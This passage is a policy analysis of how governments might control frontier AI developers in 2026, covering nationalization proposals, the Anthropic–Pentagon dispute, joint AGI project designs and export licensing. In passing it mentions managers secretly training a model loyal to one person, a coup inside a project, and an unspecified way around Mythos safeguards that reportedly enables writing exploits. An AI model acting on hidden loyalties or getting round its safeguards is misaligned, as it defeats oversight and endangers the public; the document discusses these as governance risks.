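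The most important limit is timing. Egloff rejects the mid-nineteenth century, when privateering ended, as a guide to cyber operations. Britain then had more influence over events at sea than any country has in cyberspace, and it protected its merchants, while states today mostly leave companies to defend themselves. The late sixteenth and late seventeenth centuries, when navies were still developing and private force was normal, fit better. *Of Hackers and Privateers* (Vostoupal and Uhlířová, 2024) draws more on the end of privateering, examining why it declined in order to address the difficulty of holding states responsible for the hackers they employ.

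Frontier AI only partly resembles either period. The American lead over China amounts to months, so no country dominates AI as Britain dominated the sea, which counts against using 1856 as a model. But the cost of entry is closer to that of the later period. Egloff notes that a moderately well-funded group can keep up a hacking campaign with skilled people and protected network access, much as an early privateer needed little more than a ship and a crew. Training a frontier model is more like building a nineteenth-century battle fleet, which few could afford. Unlike those fleets, which governments owned, most frontier models belong to private companies.

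## Nationalization and state ownership stakes

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and the chief executive of OpenAI, Sam Altman, all backed some form of public ownership of AI companies, and critics called all their proposals nationalization. The word covers four arrangements. A state can buy or seize a whole company. It can take a compulsory stake with voting rights, or accept a donated stake without them. It can also control what a company does without owning any of it. Only a full purchase or seizure could count as absorption, which requires that the company's people, assets and command all pass to the state.

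### The proposals of 2026

Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in early June. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax, as Gioino explains in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026). The fund would eventually pay dividends to Americans. Its votes and equal board representation would let the government block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders argues that the companies built their models from the public's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment.

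Trump's idea was much vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Officials had already held early talks about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as household dividends, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. The idea also fitted the administration's existing practice, since the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including Intel, according to an estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

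In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the same share, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Trump had said in June that he had spoken to all the companies, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by 6 July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

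Two proposals by writers outside government go further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) want the state to step in only if the companies fail financially. The companies' research and product work would move to public bodies modeled on the national laboratories and overseen by Congress. Their computing would run like a water or electricity utility, under local or regional ownership.

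In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should confiscate AI companies without waiting for them to fail or compensating their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, which he says makes its ownership a question of sovereignty. He wrote the essay partly because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out.

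| Proposal | People | Assets | Command | Absorption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation (Ackerman) | Only those who agree to stay | To the state | To the state | Yes, if enough staff stay |
| Public laboratories (Schneier and Sanders) | Those who accept civil-service pay | To public bodies | To public bodies | Yes, if enough staff stay |
| Half the stock, with votes (Senator Sanders) | Stay with the company | Company keeps the weights; state gets half the shares | State can block decisions | No |
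| Donated 5 percent (OpenAI) | Stay with the company | State gets a claim on profits | Stays with the company | No |
| Contract allowing any lawful use (Pentagon) | Stay with the company | Stay with the company | State decides on its own uses | No |

The senator's bill comes closest to absorption but falls short of it, because holding half the board seats would let the government stop a release but not order one against the other directors' wishes.

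### Critics and replies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Ma reports that Sacks feared a central government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior. This objection is serious when the state owns and directs the models, but weak when it holds only a small non-voting stake. A government can also seek some of these powers without owning a stake, by demanding them in a contract.

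The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses conflicts of interest. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares, and that purchasing officials may favor companies the government partly owns. They doubt that a company's gift of shares to the government is voluntary when the government also controls the company's contracts, permits and antitrust cases. They also worry that a government with a large stake could restrict the use of a model for criticism.

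The conflict of interest is the most persuasive of these objections, and it applies particularly well to OpenAI's offer. The government would hold a stake worth $42.6 billion, which would give it a reason to protect the company's value, but it would have no vote to restrain the company. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the utilities it licensed to succeed, and this affected its judgment even though it owned no shares in them.

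R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the criticism to every form of public ownership, including equity stakes and profit-sharing, which it calls "soft" nationalization. It argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support, which would weaken competition. It favors broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

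Cato's scholars also point out that Norway and Alaska built their public funds from resources the state already owned. Senator Sanders replies that AI is built on a public resource more valuable than oil. If he is right, the public has a claim to some of the money, but an ordinary tax could collect it. He separately argues for board votes so that the government can block harmful decisions. Critics who reject public ownership still have to explain who else would block them, though a licensing authority could do so.

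### What American law allows

Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the legal means of confiscation. This 1950 law lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before others, but it does not let the president take the company. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The power over orders expressly excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to keep researchers at work.

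A developer might be able to refuse even a compulsory order. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally refuse an order if the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not provide, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product, and its case would be stronger if the government wanted the model retrained.

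The president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize a company. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had neither. The government's authority to take smaller stakes is also in question. According to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), there was no legal mechanism in June 2026 for giving the public shares in AI companies. Huddleston and DeHaven say the administration made its existing equity deals without clear general authority from Congress.

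In 1918 Congress let President Wilson put the telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office, and the government returned them to their owners in July 1919. The state controlled the companies for a year without buying them. This would be harder with an AI developer, which has to keep producing better models, than it was with a telephone network that could run for a year much as it had before.

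Any permanent taking would also require just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which rules out Ackerman's plan to pay nothing. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar whom Huddleston and DeHaven cite, argues that the senator's bill is a taking too, because a forced transfer of half a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. The government would owe no compensation if the transfer were a valid tax, but courts have not ruled on a tax like this one.

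At the March valuation, buying all of OpenAI would cost $852 billion, more than four times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the whole federal research portfolio. If a court treated the 50 percent tax as a taking, the government would owe OpenAI's shareholders about $426 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, buying both companies would cost about $1.85 trillion. The government would also have to cover any losses, and OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg.

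These prices are uncertain because a funding round prices only a small block of new shares, and the whole company might be worth much more or less on the day of a takeover. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, so the government would owe the full price even if half the researchers resigned the following week.

### The soft nationalization thesis

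Supporters of the soft nationalization thesis think the government mainly wants control over AI uses that affect national security, and they expect it to get most of what it wants without paying for ownership. It can build up control gradually through reporting duties, staff clearances, limits on customers, contract terms, and conditions on computing power. They expect it to try full ownership only as a last resort, because that would bring lawsuits and disrupt large companies whose other products depend on AI.

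Skeptics reply that this treats AI too much like an ordinary industry. If officials came to believe that superintelligence would decide the future of civilization, they would get around the legal and financial obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something very like it. The two sides disagree mainly about how alarmed officials will become, which nobody can settle yet. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests the narrower question of whether measures short of ownership give the government control.

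### The Pentagon dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

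Those bans were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, so its veto depended on the Pentagon honoring the contract.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A few days later, just after the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain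 risk, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first statute. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

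The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized.

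On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. For now, Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban and the boycott by defense contractors, but the Pentagon's ban on Claude in its own work stands.

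The dispute supports the soft nationalization thesis in one respect, because the government wanted control over how it could use the model and did not try to buy the company. But its measures did not produce that control, as Anthropic kept both restrictions. The Pentagon began removing a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's newer model.

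Having many other customers made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but by May its annualized revenue was almost $47 billion.

Other developers may find it harder to refuse. In January Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is plausible, especially for smaller companies that depend on defense work. The government also has regulatory tools that do not depend on its purchases, such as its June 2026 export order.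 The thesis may therefore describe the industry as a whole better than it describes Anthropic.

### How China steers its developers

China's government steers its private developers mainly through rules, computing allocations and contracts, but it also takes very small ownership stakes. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. OpenAI reportedly offered Washington 5 percent, but a board seat gives the state a direct say in decisions, which a larger stake without votes would not.

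Beijing also has more ways than Washington to stop researchers from leaving. In 2025 the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly held some researchers' passports. Yet China has not taken over its top AI companies. If a government with that much power over companies and travel prefers steering developers to owning them, an American takeover looks even less promising. But Beijing may have less need to own them, because a Chinese developer would have little hope of defeating the military in court, as Anthropic did in California.

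### What the state would get

If Congress passed a statute to take over a leading American developer and paid its shareholders, the state would own the model weights, the code and the research records. It would get much less of the computing hardware, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. The state could take over those contracts, as the Crown took over the East India Company's, but it would have to keep paying the rent.

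Schneier and Sanders note that frontier models depreciate within months as newer ones appear, so the weights would soon lose much of their value. If the researchers left, the government could have paid hundreds of billions of dollars for a model that, within a year, was no better than one anyone could download. The appeals court's reasoning points to the same problem. The Pentagon was worried about how Anthropic might design Claude, and owning the existing weights would not give the state the skill to design the next version.

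Unlike the soldiers of 1859, researchers could resign, and many would have other jobs to go to. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than the leading developers pay their top researchers, so during a boom rivals would quickly hire the best of them. Schneier and Sanders are planning for a crash, when rivals would have less to offer, so their scheme is more realistic than taking over a thriving company.

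Employees might also leave for reasons other than money. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket reproduced by Clearinghouse. Signing a brief is much easier than resigning, and the signatories may not be typical, but some people at rival companies cared enough to take Anthropic's side. If the government nationalized a developer to remove limits on military use, it might drive away some of the people it most needed.

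The government could keep more of the researchers by leaving them off its own payroll. Contractors, including universities, run sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, and their staff are not civil servants. The Atomic Energy Commission ran its plants similarly. Under this model, the state would own a nationalized developer's weights and decide how to use them, while a contractor employed the researchers at closer to market pay. This is probably the version of nationalization most likely to work, though it falls short of full absorption because the researchers would not become state employees.

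The government has no known frontier model of its own, so it probably could not run a developer's research without the existing staff. It would also have to keep most of the managers, as the Crown kept the East India Company's London staff, and depend on them to explain what it had bought.

Absorption therefore works poorly for taking over a leading developer while its rivals are hiring, and somewhat better after a financial collapse. Taking over all the leading American developers at once would leave researchers with fewer places to go, but foreign companies and new startups could still hire them. The government would also owe shareholders trillions of dollars at 2026 valuations.

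## A joint government project

A government could direct frontier AI without buying every developer by setting up one large project and making it the only practical place to train the best models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The new program would aim to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.

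Writers on AI policy have proposed three main designs: a project under the US government alone, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and an international organization largely owned by states. All three would include some developers and make it hard or illegal for the rest to compete.

### A project under the US government

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the government has moved AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Many of the leading developers' employees might work for the project, some as contractors. The president could halt training at any time, and a board created by Congress would decide whether each new large model was safe to train.

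Companies outside the project could keep their offices, staff and existing models, but they would lose access to new computing power. The Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority and control the distribution of some scarce materials. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if the president sent the best chips to the project, this could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. It is disputed whether the act allows this without new approval from Congress or the courts. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A chip shortage would make those findings easier to defend.

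Barnett and Scher describe a similar national project, which would absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. They think the government may well try it, but that it would be too dangerous. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of national income in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion a year today.

### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and Western companies. It would grow in five phases:

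1. The member states agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers have already claimed the current one.
2. The pilot trains one frontier model under strict security. Users in member states get access online, or licensed companies and agencies receive the weights and sell access themselves.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger computing cluster and a larger model.
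4. The partnership folds in the remaining private and national developers.
5. The partnership offers rival states information, and possibly inspections, to show that it does not threaten them.

The model for the joint project is the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allies who pay more get more technology and earlier access. Belfield admits that the program is notorious for delays and rising costs. The US government would probably make the final decisions. Allies and companies could object or leave, but they could not outvote it.

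In Belfield's fourth phase, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Belfield says the phase would not involve "banning" private developers from frontier training. Developers that stayed out could train smaller models, build on the partnership's models, or buy older chips once the partnership had moved on to newer ones.

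The denial is fair if the partnership only gets priority for chips, because a developer that waits longer for them is at a disadvantage but can still compete. If governments required chips to be sold only to the partnership, that would in effect be a prohibition, because it would end frontier training by outsiders without taking them over. It would take hold gradually, because developers could go on using the chips they already owned. Its threshold would also rise with the technology, so an outsider might eventually match the partnership's previous model but not its current one.

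A developer might find a supplier's sales contract harder to challenge in court than a law against training, but the choice between them would make little difference to its business. The state would not keep the capability entirely for itself, because the companies inside the project would still build frontier models and profit from them. In this respect they would resemble the East India Company with its monopoly, except that Washington would have the final say from the start.

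### An international organization

The usual model for an international project is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pooled money for particle accelerators that small countries could not afford alone. But CERN's research has little military use, so rival states can share it. Belfield thinks a shared project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI matters to armed forces and the risk of theft is high.

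*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, recommends a different precedent, Intelsat. States founded the organization in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so it considers Intelsat a better match.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty based on this idea. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The draft leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, off the list of founders in the hope of making membership more acceptable to China, but Taiwan could join later. The organization would own the models and hire one or more existing developers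 to build them. Members would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model unless the organization approved and could check that the model would not automate AI research.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that followed the rules 10 percent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

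The draft treaty, however, omits the founders' consent and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the remaining shares and only voting shares counted, America's 52 percent would be 52 out of 77, just over two thirds. America could then make every major decision alone, which the design was supposed to prevent.

Intelsat also began with an American majority under a temporary agreement. The permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent. Forethought's treaty would be temporary too, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a country that had held most of the control over AGI for five years might have little reason to give it up.

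| | Centralized US project | Allied partnership | Intelsat-style organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US government | Member states and companies jointly | The organization, whose shares belong to states and investors |
| Decision authority | The president, with a board that can block unsafe training | US government, after consulting allies and companies | Member states, voting by share |
| What firms inside hand over | Staff and frontier research | Independent frontier training, in return for a share of the profits | Ownership of the models they build under contract |
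| What happens to firms outside | They cannot get enough chips for frontier training | They get older chips and build smaller models | They need approval to train above the limit |

The three designs combine several historical approaches. A centralized project would absorb developers whose staff and models passed to the state, while the other two designs would mostly hire developers. All three could bar outsiders from frontier training. The Intelsat-style organization would also act as a licensing authority, because it could approve exceptions to such a ban.

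### The case for a single project

Supporters expect a joint project to reduce racing between companies. A developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on safety, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one limit at which work must stop, and no Western competitor would gain by ignoring it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that regulation could also restrain several companies. Competitors can also make each other safer by examining one another's models and publishing safety research. The benefit of a single project depends partly on how well governments would regulate several companies.

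A single project might also increase the American lead over China. If it pooled the West's chips, it could move faster at first and then have time to slow down when the models became dangerous. But China could pool its own chips in response, perhaps more quickly. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

A government project might protect model weights better than AI companies do. The research organization RAND defines five levels of protection for weights. In 2024 no AI company met the third, according to Belfield, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign intelligence services. A government project could vet its staff closely and make them work in sealed rooms without their own phones, though this would probably hurt recruitment and slow research. It would also be a more valuable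 target, and Forethought thinks centralization is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would try harder to steal them. Even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Governments could also demand the same protection from several companies instead of centralizing development.

The remaining premise is that a single government project would make accountability clearer. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and with only one project they would know whom to blame. But government control does not guarantee accountability, since officials hid the Manhattan Project from the vice president and most of Congress. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, based on personal judgment rather than measurement. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety.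 The national project comes first on security but last on peacefulness and protection against misuse, and private projects come first only on feasibility.

Barnett and Scher also mention that if advanced AI brings enough power, a state may have to centralize it to keep its monopoly on violence. This reason is closer to the history of privateers and company armies. It is a good reason for firm state control, but not necessarily for a single developer, since armed forces buy weapons from several manufacturers without losing control of the weapons.

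### The case against

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. No other Western organization would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so its managers could keep them for themselves. They could also secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and fewer independent experts would be able to find out.

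Defenders can reply that the government could limit the project's powers and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a monopoly can drop a rule once it is powerful enough to ignore whoever made it, whereas a company facing rivals has to offer good products to survive. This objection is strong against a purely national project and somewhat weaker against one in which several governments hold real vetoes.

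Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. That would take a very rapid burst of AI progress, because otherwise competitors would soon catch up.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues) warns that a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligent AIs. The warning concerns today's companies, but it applies at least as well to a state monopoly. In the alternative the paper recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, developers publish all AI research, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. This would prevent a monopoly, but it would give up the secrecy that supporters of a single project want.

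If a single project's researchers misjudged how to keep a model under control, no independent Western developer would be trying another method at the same scale. Belfield concedes that centralizing could stifle variety in how developers train models. Theft or sabotage would also do more damage if the West had put its best models and chips in one place.

The danger of faster racing between states depends most on who belongs to the project. A national project could look to China like an attempt to gain a decisive military advantage, and China might respond with its own project or sabotage. Barnett and Scher estimate that in this scenario the risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule are high, and the risk of misuse by terrorists and others is low. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

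Belfield thinks including allies would reduce the fear of a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to persuade allies and companies to join one in secret. That is plausible, but the partnership would still exclude China and deny it the best chips.

### Safeguards inside a project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralized project.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What it should prevent |
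|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Staff report at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed danger appears | Leaders learning of a danger too late |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer stops need senior approval | Training that continues despite warning signs |
| Independent board | Civilian experts approve or block new large models and their use in research | Leaders accepting too much risk |
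| Audit and risk teams | One team tests the safety measures, and another estimates the remaining risk | Safety staff judging their own work |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises, such as a threat of war or the theft of weights | Racing a rival who is not close, or improvising in a crisis |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check what other countries' chips are doing | A treaty that nobody can verify |
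| Limits on automated research | The board caps how much AI systems may speed up AI research | Research that moves too fast for people to review |

The reporting rules include an emergency channel modeled on one that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. The American channel cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The geopolitics division is a response to a mistake in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists overestimated German progress.

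Technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, deploying it or giving it new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet show conclusively that models much more capable than today's are safe, so the rules would probably delay AGI. A government in a hurry would be tempted to weaken them.

These safeguards address accidents much better than abuse by the state. The board would judge technical safety but would have no say over how the government used a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse largely excludes the concentration of power from the study, but does include a plan for responding to a coup attempt by people inside the project. The response might be an emergency shutdown or military intervention, neither of which would help much if the president or senior commanders were behind the coup.

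Forethought's international design is meant to physically restrain its strongest member, the United States. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them. If the technology allowed it, the organization would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock a model. But someone has to unlock a model before it can run, and whoever controls the computers then might be able to copy it.

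### Government efforts by December 2026

No government had publicly started a project like these by early December 2026. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it is a task force to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The week before, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which is almost the opposite of government command.

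The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is somewhat closer to a joint government project. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI tools, some of them from private developers. Those developers keep their staff, chips and model weights, and continue to compete with one another. At most, the mission resembles the start of an allied partnership, but no allies take part in it.

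### Which precedent fits

The takeover of the East India Company's armies is the best precedent for developers inside a centralized project. It suggests that the government should keep existing managers and contracts in place and get staff consent before the transfer. If the project controlled the chips, researchers who resigned would have few other places in the United States to do the same work. The precedent also supports Belfield's phases over a sudden takeover. During the pilot, officials would learn how frontier training works, much as the Board of Control learned the Company's business before 1858.

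The same precedent is little help in predicting how foreign rivals would react. Britain took over an army in territory it already controlled, which gave no other power a reason to do the same. A joint AI project would be an attempt to change the balance of power between states, and China could respond by speeding up its own work.

For rivals, the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering, is a closer comparison. The project's members would control chips, as the declaration's signatories controlled ports. Under Forethought's proposal, they would offer cooperative outsiders cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. But the declaration let every state keep its navy, whereas Forethought's terms would require China to stop training frontier models on its own while an organization with an American majority continued. China's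 models are only months behind the best American ones, so it would give up far more than the small states that gave up privateering in exchange for safer commerce.

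## Licensing regimes for frontier models

In 2026 no American law required developers to get permission before releasing a model, but in June the Commerce Department demanded export licences for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic responded by shutting both down worldwide. Members of Congress have since drafted three bills that would give the government clearer authority to block a model.

### Four kinds of permission

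Proposals to license AI cover four kinds of permission, which give the state very different powers.

| Permission | What the state can refuse | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | A planned training run | Run and sell its existing models |
| Licence to release | Sale or publication of a finished model | Use the model internally, unless the law covers that too |
| Export licence | Access for foreigners, at home or abroad | Serve American citizens and residents |
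| Certification by outside auditors | Recognition of an auditor | Release the model, unless the law requires a certificate |

Only a licence to train takes effect before anyone can steal or misuse the model. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to judge the application by the planned computing power and the developer's safety record. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem when it granted construction permits for reactors that still had unresolved safety questions.

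If a developer needs a licence to release a model, officials can test the finished model before release. By then the developer may already be using it for research, and a thief could copy the weights.

Export licences suit goods that cross a border, but they are harder to apply to an online model, which is available to users everywhere and whose developer may not know which of them are foreign. Certification leaves the checking to private auditors. If a certificate is compulsory, an auditor can in effect veto a release, while the state's main power is to decide who may be an auditor.

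### The export order of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later, the government restricted Anthropic's models by other means.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote privately to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The administration said Amazon had raised concerns about a way around the models' safeguards and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited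 return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Someone who got past the safeguards could reportedly use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and shared by other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American customers, but the company had no quick way to tell them from foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

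On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what it would have to do to get the restrictions lifted, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The first group consisted of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, but did not describe the standards.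 Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described this more cautiously as a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that officials have sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

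Lutnick's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. His second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a rule about certain countries is a weak basis for restricting a customer in Canada. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required by the section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited.

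Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body, did such assessments. The procedure let the department act quickly, but a widely available product became unavailable without any other department having to agree.

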